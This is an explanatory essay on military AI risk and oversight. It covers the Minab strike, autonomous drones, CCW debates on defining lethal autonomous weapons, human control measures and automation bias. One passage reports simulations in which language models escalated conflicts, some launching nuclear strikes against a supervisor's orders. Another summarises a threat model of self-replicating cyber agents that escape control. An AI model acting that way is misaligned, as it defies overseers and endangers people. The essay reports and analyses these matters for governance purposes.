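# Oversight of autonomous weapons and of AI companies as a response to military AI risk

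## Military AI risk and what oversight could cover

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces in weapons, in software that helps staff choose targets and plan operations, and in cyberattacks. An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that selects and attacks targets without further human approval once a person has switched it on. The exact wording matters, and states have argued over it for years. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions to a person, who decides whether to use force. Armed forces use both, and now also general-purpose AI models, the kind that answer questions and write code for ordinary customers.

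Proposals for oversight would govern either autonomous weapons, mainly through international law, or the companies that train general-purpose AI models. People often argue for both together, but the two kinds of oversight cover different things and are meant to prevent different harms.

### The risks

Mistaken or unlawful attacks are the military AI risk with the most evidence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed old intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts in civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The main AI tool was Palantir's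 Maven Smart System, which combines satellite imagery with other intelligence and presents possible targets to planners. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

It is unclear how much the AI was to blame. Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cautions that the reporting does not establish that any AI system decided by itself to attack a school, and the US commander in the region says humans made the final decisions. The safest reading is that the software sped up a process that already contained inaccurate data.

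Unintended escalation happens when a machine's actions or advice cause a crisis or war to grow without any government having chosen that. The evidence comes from simulations, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two sets of them. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models play the leaders of rival nations, with moves ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, while another model worked out the consequences. All five models escalated early to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves were still more common, but most of the models showed violent or nuclear escalation in rare cases. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. All of these models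 are now old, and playing a president in a text game is very different from serving a military staff. The results are a reason to test models before anyone relies on them in a crisis, but they probably don't support much more than that.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that non-state armed groups and criminal organisations will also use autonomous weapons. The ICRC cites no documented case, but the low price of the parts makes the warning plausible. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe the drone chose its final target itself, using an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. That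 conclusion comes from one side in the war, but reporters saw and photographed the same kind of module in the wreckage of two other drones. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone had no encryption, so the experts could read its terrain images and code. Some of the drones landed largely intact without exploding, and an armed group that recovered one might read its computer just as easily.

Loss of control means a system keeps doing harm that its operators do not want and cannot stop. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that this is most likely to happen with software built to attack computer networks, because software can copy itself. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

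The last risk is the concentration of force in few hands. Rulers have always needed many people's cooperation to use force, and weapons that need no crew reduce that number. The available evidence is expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, with each expert free to revise after seeing the others' reasons. The five most severe risks included power centralisation and a category covering weapons and cyberattacks. For both, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe within five years, meaning about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10% even if governments and companies took practical countermeasures. The panel was rating the concentration of power in general, of which armed force is only one part, and Saeri and colleagues describe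 the figures as a summary of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Most of the debate is about three of its rules. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) summarizes them as requiring parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions.

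The principle of distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military targets. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military target, or uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited to one. On the day of the Minab strike, another American attack released clouds of tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area in Lamerd, also in Iran, and killed 22 people. According to the Hindustan Times, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both strikes amounted to the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

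Even when an attack is aimed at a legitimate military target, proportionality forbids it if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Investigators think the drone's software in the Zaporizhzhia gas station attack was searching for propane tanks. Even if the tanks supplied army vehicles, which nobody has shown, the attacker would still have had to weigh the harm to people at the pumps against the military value of the tanks. Software that recognises a tank by its appearance does not do this weighing, so a person has to do it before the launch, without seeing the scene of the attack.

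Precautions are the checks an attacker can feasibly make before an attack, and the choice of weapon and timing that best spares civilians. Minab is a clear example of a case where the checks needed no new technology. An intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Satellite images had for years shown walls between the school and the military compound, separate entrances and a playground. US procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone did this for Minab.

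States have no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. They are discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the CCW has 128 states parties, which decide by consensus. The talks take place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the group received two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

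### Four questions about oversight

People who agree that military AI needs more oversight may want quite different things. To be specific, a proposal needs to state what would be overseen, when, by whom, and what power the overseers would have to stop what they see.

At least three forms of oversight were available in the Minab case. Target vetting, in which the armed forces' own staff review a single target before a strike, was the only one of the three that could have prevented the deaths, but a commander may skip it. The Pentagon's investigation covered a whole chain of decisions, but it was internal and took place after the strike. In September 2026, officials said the report had been nearly complete for months, and the Pentagon had still not released it. The UN-backed mission also came after the strike. It had the advantage of being outside the American government, but its report is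 not binding.

The drones that investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator. Once such a drone is in the air, nobody can watch through its camera or call it back, so any control has to come earlier, when engineers design it, when an army tests and buys it, or when a soldier chooses where and when to use it. The ICRC wants states to act earlier still, and points to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which banned those weapons before their use became widespread.

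The same questions apply to an AI company. An overseer might examine one model or the developer's safety practices as a whole, and might do so during training, before release or when the armed forces become a customer. The overseer might be the company itself, an outside auditor or a public authority. It might have no power to stop anything, be able only to publish its findings, or be able to block a release by legal order. Much of the disagreement about supervising AI developers is about how much of this power an overseer should have.

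### Why weapons and developers need separate oversight

Even strict supervision of the big AI companies would not cover every autonomous weapon, and the Zaporizhzhia drone is a good example. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that software of this kind relies on computer vision, with engineers training a program on thousands of images until it recognises a category such as "military truck" or "person". The program then runs on the drone's small onboard computer. Nothing in the published findings points to a general-purpose model, so inspections of every leading AI developer could reveal nothing about this drone. The V2U, another Russian drone with the same Nvidia chip, has an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor and many Chinese parts, so its makers did not need a specialised military supplier.

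General-purpose AI models also have military uses that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Claude is a general-purpose model from Anthropic, a company in dispute with the Pentagon over the limits it sets on military use. It ran inside Maven during the Iran war and, according to The Decoder, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A treaty limited to machines that select and attack targets by themselves would not cover Claude, which is not a weapon, or Maven, as long as people decide what to strike. Nor would it cover planning software. Fujimoto and Benz describe command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and they expect partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to bring the most advanced models into such tools. Language models are already used in cyber operations. Dubber and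 Lazar cite confirmation from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units have used them to process stolen mailboxes, translate documents and outline networks.

Another reason for oversight to cover developers is that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz take this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Because governments led the nuclear work, a treaty between them bound the people who did it. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations.

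Even together, oversight of autonomous weapons and of AI companies would not fully cover a case like Minab. Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, while Palantir says that identifying such deficiencies is not its responsibility. Palantir neither makes the missile nor trains the model. Neither a weapons treaty nor an audit of Anthropic would have turned up the analyst's note from 2019.

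### The objection that the debate looks at the wrong weapons

Dubber and Lazar think the argument over "killer robots" has drawn attention away from a worse danger, the loss of control over military software. In their view, AI safety researchers worry about loss of control, but mostly in the abstract and with a future superintelligence in mind. Ethicists of military AI study concrete systems, but nearly always physical ones, and they ask who is responsible for a death or whether machines make war too tempting. Unlike software, a physical weapon out of control runs out of fuel and ammunition, so one rogue machine is closer to an industrial accident than to a global catastrophe.

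Some researchers fear the military AI cyber agent, a fully autonomous program that plans and carries out cyber operations. To argue that someone could build one, they go through the seven stages of a standard model of cyberattacks, from reconnaissance to the final action against the target. For the first six, they find AI tools that already do the work, or nearly do. The weak point in 2025 was the final stage, where the agent must decide for itself what to do inside a messy real network. They described a reliable planner for that stage as technically possible but not yet a reality.

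States still have reasons to build such agents. They can coerce others with few resources by threatening electricity, water and fuel supplies, and a small state might want a system that retaliates automatically even after an enemy has destroyed the state's leadership. On this account, replication makes the danger catastrophic. An agent that has spread copies or fragments of itself over many networks survives the loss of any one machine, and defenders can never be sure they have found every piece.

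Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that autonomous systems are too brittle to work without supervision. They reply that network traffic follows fixed protocols, so a program can read it far more easily than a battlefield. They add that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017, though each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt. The second objection is that a large model would be detected because of the traffic it creates when it copies itself. They cite several breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network before anyone noticed. The third is that a ban would be better. They doubt a ban would work, because a state cannot reveal its cyber weapons for inspection without making them useless, and because code leaks in a way that uranium does not. They would rather limit the spread of such tools, invest in defences,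 and keep manual controls and offline backups for essential services.

The reply about the worms is weaker than it looks, because a worm of a few hundred kilobytes runs on almost anything, while a model able to plan an operation needs a lot of computing power and runs slowly when split across hijacked machines. Dubber and Lazar concede the delays and call them engineering hurdles. They may be right, but the catastrophic part of their case depends on somebody solving those problems. The point about where attention goes is stronger, and it applies beyond cyber agents. Ordinary cruise missiles hit the school in Minab after AI helped people choose targets, a process that involved neither a killer robot nor a rogue program.

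## What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Diplomats at the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) have disagreed since 2014 about what the term covers. Any new rules will apply only to weapons that meet the definition. A broad definition would include equipment that more than twenty countries already own, such as naval guns that find and shoot down missiles by themselves, which entered service in 1980. The narrowest definitions would probably cover no weapon that anyone has built.

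### The definitions side by side

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense both use short definitions built on the verbs "select" and "engage" (attack). Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes both definitions alongside the GGE's drafts, most of which add "identify". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the draft of 18 December 2025. Another draft followed in June 2026, and the group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, as paragraph 25 of its report. Directive 3000.09, cited here in its January 2023 version, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

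| Definition | What the system can do | When a human choice of target takes it out |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | "Select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention" | Not specified |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | When the weapon is meant to attack only targets or groups that an operator selected (a "semi-autonomous" weapon) |
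| GGE draft, December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" | Not specified |
| GGE draft, June 2026 | The same three functions, "without intervention by a human operating the system" | When the personnel behind the attack determine the specific target or group of targets |
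| Paragraph 25, September 2026, as the Chair explained it | The system "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets by itself | When the personnel have themselves determined the target or "specific group of targets" |

Under the notes to the December draft, a weapon still counts even if a human operator set the parameters of its targets or a particular use kills nobody. States may also change the characterisation later or exclude certain types of system.

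None of these texts defines selection. In practice, people first load a target profile, such as the outline of a tank or the signal of a radar, and the machine then searches for a match. Sari points out that "selecting" could mean this whole process or only the machine's part.

The verb "identify" caused more trouble. Varella (2025) covered the September 2025 session for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will in *Make It or Break It*. She reports that some states took "identify" to mean recognising an object that fits a profile, while others took it to mean drawing up the profile. The ICRC warned that the second reading would exclude many autonomous weapons, because they cannot draw up their own profiles. The December draft's note on target parameters largely removes that problem.

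Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, concludes that the list of verbs matters less than how tasks are divided between operator and machine. That seems right, and the group reached roughly the same conclusion. The distinction in paragraph 25 depends mostly on whether the personnel or the machine picks the individual target.

### How the Chair explained paragraph 25

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained how he understood the paragraph a few hours before it was adopted. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he first said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, so neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function affects whether it counts. The group had considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it.

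Suppose a company sells a drone for piloted strikes that also has a mode for finding and attacking vehicles on its own. The drone counts as a lethal autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 because that mode exists, whereas under a purpose test the seller could call the mode a secondary feature. Earlier that week, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland had opposed a reference to design as another loophole that would narrow the scope.

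In den Bosch also distinguished a group of targets from a class of targets. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, and his example was a particular formation they had identified. If an officer spots a column of eight tanks on a road and sends munitions against it, the officer has chosen the targets and the munitions fall outside the definition. If the officer sends the same munitions to attack any tank inside a ten-kilometre square, the definition applies, because the officer has chosen only a class of targets and the machine chooses the individual tanks.

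Bangladesh, the ICRC, Panama and Colombia had preferred "a group of specific targets". Bangladesh argued that "a specific group of targets" could let a system pick individual targets within a broader category. In den Bosch kept his word order and recorded the explanation instead. That settles the meaning for now, but a statement in a meeting record is weaker than the text, and a later negotiator could ignore it.

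Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan had a different concern about the same sentence. Ireland's delegate argued that the longer a weapon operates, and the farther it travels, the less an operator can rely on the original assessment of the target. For example, a column of tanks on a road at noon may have moved by evening, and civilian trucks may be there instead. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The statement In den Bosch made on the final evening did not address this.

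His two main points can also conflict. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself might be used to attack a tank that its crew had picked. The drone is a LAWS if judged by its capability, but not, in that attack, if judged by who chose the target. In den Bosch told delegates to read the sentences of the paragraph together. This probably means that the weapon counts and the particular attack does not, but another reader could reasonably disagree.

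### Six test cases

A landmine kills without an operator, yet states do not treat it as a LAWS. One of the CCW's protocols defines a mine as a munition that the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle sets off. Sari argues that such a device selects nothing, because selection needs alternatives and criteria for choosing between them, and a mine only reacts. There is also a practical reason to exclude mines, since this protocol already regulates them. Sari's argument works well for a pressure plate but would work less well for a mine with sensors that compared each passing vehicle with a stored profile. That mine would do much the same as a hunting drone, though it would not move. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is nearly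 the protocol's wording for a mine.

Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in defence gun, is a much better fit. It searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, without operator input during the engagement. On a plain reading, it meets every definition in the table. The United Kingdom disagreed in 2018. It accepted that Phalanx detects targets using parameters set by its controller, but denied that the gun can both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. In den Bosch's explanation largely rules out this view, because limiting a system to a class of targets does not exclude it from the definition if the machine chooses within that class. States that want to exempt defensive guns would do better to rely on the draft's note that states may later exclude certain types of system.

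The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Its operators launch it into an area they have chosen, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signals, and attacks any match without further confirmation. People choose the area and the class of target, but the Harpy selects the specific radar to attack, and all the definitions cover it.

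A drone that homes on a target its pilot has locked is not a lethal autonomous weapon, because the pilot chose the target. Under Directive 3000.09, it would be semi-autonomous. Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. If the operator fires one expecting it to find a particular radar or vehicle, it is an ordinary homing weapon. Sari notes that if the operator widens the same missile's search to let it attack any target in a class, it starts to resemble the Harpy.

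Sari's standard example of an autonomous weapon is a drone that hunts any tank in an area, and the wording of a definition matters most in this case. The drone cannot invent the category "tank" or decide that tanks are worth attacking, so a definition that required it to draw up its own target profile would exclude it, even though no person chooses which tank it hits. The drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the Directive, the ICRC's definition, and paragraph 25 as in den Bosch explained it.

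Software that lists targets for a person to approve, such as Maven, does not count under any of the definitions because it applies no force, even if its suggestions strongly influence that person. An August 2024 draft came closer to including such software by covering systems that identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the group dropped that phrase in November. The drafts still refer to weapons combined with technological components, which Sari reads as allowing the autonomous functions to be in a component other than the weapon. If an army connected the same target-listing software directly to armed drones and removed the approval step, the combination would be a LAWS.

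### The dispute over "lethal"

China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States want to keep the word "lethal" because it is in the group's mandate. Varella lists thirteen states that consider it unnecessary, including Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines and Switzerland. IHL does not classify weapons by lethality, and these states see death as an effect of using a weapon rather than a characteristic of it. An autonomous weapon can also injure people or destroy objects without killing anyone.

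In the final week, Panama added that a definition limited to killing would reinterpret existing law, which also protects civilians from injury and protects civilian property. This overstates the effect, because the existing rules apply to every weapon, whatever definition a new instrument contains. A narrow definition would not make any unlawful attack lawful, but it would exclude some weapons from the new rules.

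The compromise keeps the word "lethal" but weakens it. A draft of May 2025 defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death to a person, but in den Bosch deleted this in September 2025 because he thought it unnecessary. He kept the note that a system is not excluded from the definition because a particular use causes no loss of life. A year later, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the opening sentence, to satisfy states that wanted lethality to play a larger part in the definition. Ireland and New Zealand were wary, since the addition could narrow the definition or contradict the note. In his final statement, in den Bosch said that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, which suggests that a weapon is lethal if it could kill, even if a particular use does not.

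A stricter reading of "lethal", as "made to kill people", would exclude the Harpy even if its attack killed a radar's crew, because its target is the radar. It would also exclude Phalanx and a drone that hunted electrical transformers.

### What a broad or narrow definition would leave out

Even a broad definition such as paragraph 25 leaves out mines, homing weapons whose target a person picked, and targeting software with a human approval step. But it also includes weapons that few people are worried about. At the first 2026 session, some delegations cautioned that the draft could cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces can use lawfully. The usual reply, which Varella reports from several delegations, is that the definition doesn't ban the weapons it covers, and that states can decide what to ban in a separate part of the text.

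This is logically correct but politically less reassuring. Any later limit on, say, how long a LAWS may operate without supervision would apply to the gun on every ship unless states wrote an exception, so a country with such guns has an ordinary reason to want them excluded from the definition from the start.

A narrow definition can exclude nearly every weapon. Sari writes that a weapon with full autonomy in choosing targets would have to discover possible targets, build up intelligence on each, check the quality of that intelligence, validate the target and confirm it just before the attack. He thinks this is unrealistic at present, because it needs roughly the computing power of an intelligence centre and judgements about the reliability of sources that current machine learning cannot replicate. Even headquarters automate only separate steps of the process. If a treaty covered only weapons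 that do all of this, states could sign it without giving anything up.

Varella suspects that some governments want exactly that, or want the argument over definitions to continue so that negotiations never start. She observes that the supporters of "lethal" are the most heavily militarised states and their allies, but this pattern fits an honest worry about existing weapons as well as it fits obstruction. Her stronger point is that many delegations had already said a working definition was enough, since negotiators could settle the details later. Türkiye still treats paragraph 25 as only a working definition; in the same United Nations transcript, its delegate called the characterisation descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

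### Evidence of autonomous attacks

Claims that autonomous weapons have already attacked people are common, but few cases are documented. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of their use on the battlefield but names no case. Activists quoted by the Associated Press in November 2026 were more cautious, saying that armed drones able to strike independently had been deployed in select instances but not widely.

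The most frequently cited case is from Libya, where Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions reportedly attacked retreating forces in March 2020. A UN Panel of Experts described the munitions as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari objects that, even at face value, the panel's account does not establish that the munitions developed, checked and validated their own targets. That is a demanding standard, and a weapon can meet paragraph 25 without reaching it. More importantly, the panel's phrase describes a capability and does not show that any particular munition in Libya found its target without an operator, so the case is weak evidence of an autonomous attack.

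The gas station attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is better documented. Ukrainian experts examined the drone and found no antennas, so it is hard to argue that a pilot chose the target during the flight. Someone could still have chosen this gas station before the launch, which would make the drone closer to a cruise missile. The finding that the software was searching for propane tanks points to a machine choosing a target within a class. That finding would be much stronger if investigators from outside Ukraine examined the code.

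Investigators often cannot tell from wreckage alone whether a drone chose its own target, because the same camera and computer can follow a vehicle that a pilot has locked onto or search for any vehicle of that type. They can show that the drone was capable of choosing its own target, which is enough to make it a LAWS under paragraph 25. To show that it did so in a particular attack, they also need the code and settings, or a record of the orders its crew received.

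## Human judgement and control over the use of force

An autonomous weapon needs no operator once someone has switched it on, so keeping it under human control requires specifying which decisions a person makes and when. In Geneva this became a dispute over a few words. Parts of the dispute were about very little, but one part raised the practical question of whether people who have launched a weapon must still be able to act if they change their minds.

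### The rival formulas

Campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) lists what it requires: predictable and reliable technology, a user with accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, a chance to intervene in time, and someone who answers for the result. Roff and Moyes argue that a person who presses "fire" because a computer flagged something, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) adds that accountability is only possible with such control. The obvious objection is that "meaningful" has no measure, so two governments could accept the term and still disagree about whether a given weapon meets it.

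The GGE's December 2025 draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" allows for the fact that a gun on a warship in the open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town, but it also lets a government argue that very little control is appropriate to its own context. An earlier draft, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, would have prohibited the use of LAWS without context-appropriate control and judgement. By December, the GGE had softened this to a statement that such judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use and effects of the weapons lawful. This makes it easier for a state to argue that its weapon obeyed the law even without them.

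US Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that the American delegation refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan's delegate later gave what is probably the best reply, that care is a standard of conduct while capacity is an ability to act. A commander could therefore take every care in using a weapon and still have no way to restrain it, nor might anyone else.

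The report that the group adopted in September 2026 refers to "control and human judgment", putting control first and applying "human" only to judgment. Presenting the report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch said that such control and judgment are required to comply with the international law that applies in armed conflict.

Israel and Japan supported the reversal. Israel had objected that the older phrase, read as a single concept, suggested continuous supervision of a weapon in operation. The United Kingdom argued that armed forces rely for control not only on people but also on limits built into the equipment and its governance. Norway was very sceptical of the reversal and said that the older phrase was already a major concession. In the United Nations transcript of the final week, Pakistan warned that the new word order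 could be read to mean that a machine could control itself, although people always draw the search area, set the time limit and load the target profile. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked the group to tie "human" to both nouns.

The order of the words probably matters less than either side feared. If an engineer programs a drone to shut down at the edge of a search area, and an officer draws that area on a map, the arrangement satisfies both wordings. The danger is that a government will one day cite the engineer's software alone as its "control" when no officer has considered the particular attack.

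### How long the judgement has to hold

The disagreement over the next sentence was harder to resolve. In den Bosch proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with IHL.

Suppose an officer confirms at six in the morning that the area around an ammunition depot is empty, then launches a munition that will circle there for six hours looking for military trucks. At eight, families fleeing a nearby town begin to drive through. The officer had arguably met all the requirements of in den Bosch's sentence at six. Norway objected for this reason. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean judging again when circumstances change. Pakistan made a similar point about the grammar, saying that the proviso could turn the determination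 into a substitute for control.

Ireland proposed that people should also remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore thought this impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that the Irish wording would not require constant direct control, only that whenever the law requires a judgement, somebody can apply the result to the weapon. Israel objected that international humanitarian law requires a lawful outcome but does not require a human to make a determination in each case.

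Norway, Pakistan and the ICRC all accept that a person need not steer a weapon all the time, so they do not want to abolish autonomy, as supporters of human control are often accused of wanting. They want a weapon not to keep operating after the information behind its launch is out of date. An officer can meet that demand by using a radio link, or a munition that circles for ten minutes instead of six hours.

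In den Bosch told states afterwards that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control and judgement. Some governments already interpret that narrowly. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye saying, on the evening of the adoption, that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control in every phase of use. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose its forms and methods.

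### The concrete measures

Paragraph 36 of the adopted report sets out measures an armed force can take to put the general phrase into practice. The drafts show what each measure was for and where states disagreed.

The first requirement is a responsible chain of command. The December draft required a human to assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. An identifiable person in the chain of command therefore has to consider what the weapon will do before it acts. The draft also called for due regard to ethical considerations, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped that reference.

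Limits on the operation are the most concrete part. The December draft listed limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself, but it set no figures. The ICRC would narrow the target types to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, which can change quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's military nature does not change, but its crew may be trying to surrender.

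The measure on mission parameters is meant to stop a weapon from changing its own mission. The December draft said that a system must not "significantly" modify the parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Some observers at an online consultation in January disliked the word "significantly", according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In September, in den Bosch settled on "material", which he explained was technically clearer, according to a United Nations transcript. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, so that software could update itself within limits fixed in advance. Türkiye understands the measure to allow navigation and self-protection inside parameters that a person has authorised. That seems reasonable, since a drone that flies around a storm is still on its assigned mission. A drone sent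 to find radars would be changing its mission if it found none and started looking for trucks.

The last measure is deactivation. The December wording required a weapon to be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" to have a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself, so either was enough. A drone with no antenna, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, could meet this requirement with a timer. The timer limits how long the drone is dangerous, but nobody can use it to call off an attack on a vehicle that turns out to be an ambulance.

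States also disagree about whether the measures are duties. The ICRC regards all of them as required for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary from case to case. It points out that the draft wording on limits and deactivation already said "can", so a user would need to be able to do these things but would not always have to do them. Canada does not consider the measures cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools and proposed adding "where appropriate". Norway praised in den Bosch's opening line because it left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional. This ambiguity made the text acceptable to the states in the room, but it also allows an army that skips a measure to say that it never promised to take it.

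### A worked example of the limits

The figures in this example are invented and only illustrate how the limits work. A drone searches an area for tanks and attacks whatever its software identifies as one. The area has no tanks and two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the software mistakes 1% of these vehicles for tanks. The drone sees each vehicle once and has enough munitions to attack every match.

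In 100 square kilometres there are 200 civilian vehicles, so at an error rate of one per cent the army should expect two wrongful attacks. In a single square kilometre there are two vehicles, so with the same software the expected number is 0.02, or one wrongful attack in every fifty such missions.

If a cap on engagements makes the drone stop after one attack, it can make at most one mistake. The expected number of mistakes is then the chance that it misidentifies at least one vehicle, which is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n vehicles.

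| Area searched | Civilian vehicles | Expected wrongful attacks, no cap | Expected wrongful attacks, cap of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 200 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 10 km² | 20 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 1 km² | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The cap cuts the expected harm by more than half in the large area and does almost nothing in the small one. It mainly protects against unexpected failures. The 1% might be only an average, and the software might mistake one particular model of farm truck for a tank nearly every time. Without a cap, the drone could attack a whole convoy of those trucks before anybody noticed.

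Duration matters for the same reason as area. If twenty new civilian vehicles an hour drive through the single square kilometre, a drone that stays for five hours scans a hundred more vehicles, and the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.02 to about 1. A cap on attacks can also be misleading if it applies to each drone separately. Fifty drones, each limited to one attack and each searching its own 100 square kilometres, would together make about 43 wrongful attacks.

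During the final week, a revision by in den Bosch left out the number of engagements, which some delegations thought "scale of operation" already covered. Norway, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to put it back. Norway accepted that the broader term covered it, but wanted guidance a commander could apply, and described a limit on the number of attacks allowed before somebody has to authorise more. The arithmetic supports Norway's position, because an officer can comply with a limit on "scale" by drawing a smaller area, which does nothing to protect the farm trucks.

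All of these limits make the weapons less effective militarily. If the large area also contained eight real tanks, a drone allowed only one attack could strike at most one of them.

### Whether approval by a person is control

Many people first think of human control as a person approving each attack, which only helps if that person sometimes refuses for good reasons. Psychologists have found that people tend to go along with machines, a pattern known as automation bias.

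The classic experiment is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students monitored gauges during a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of those events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

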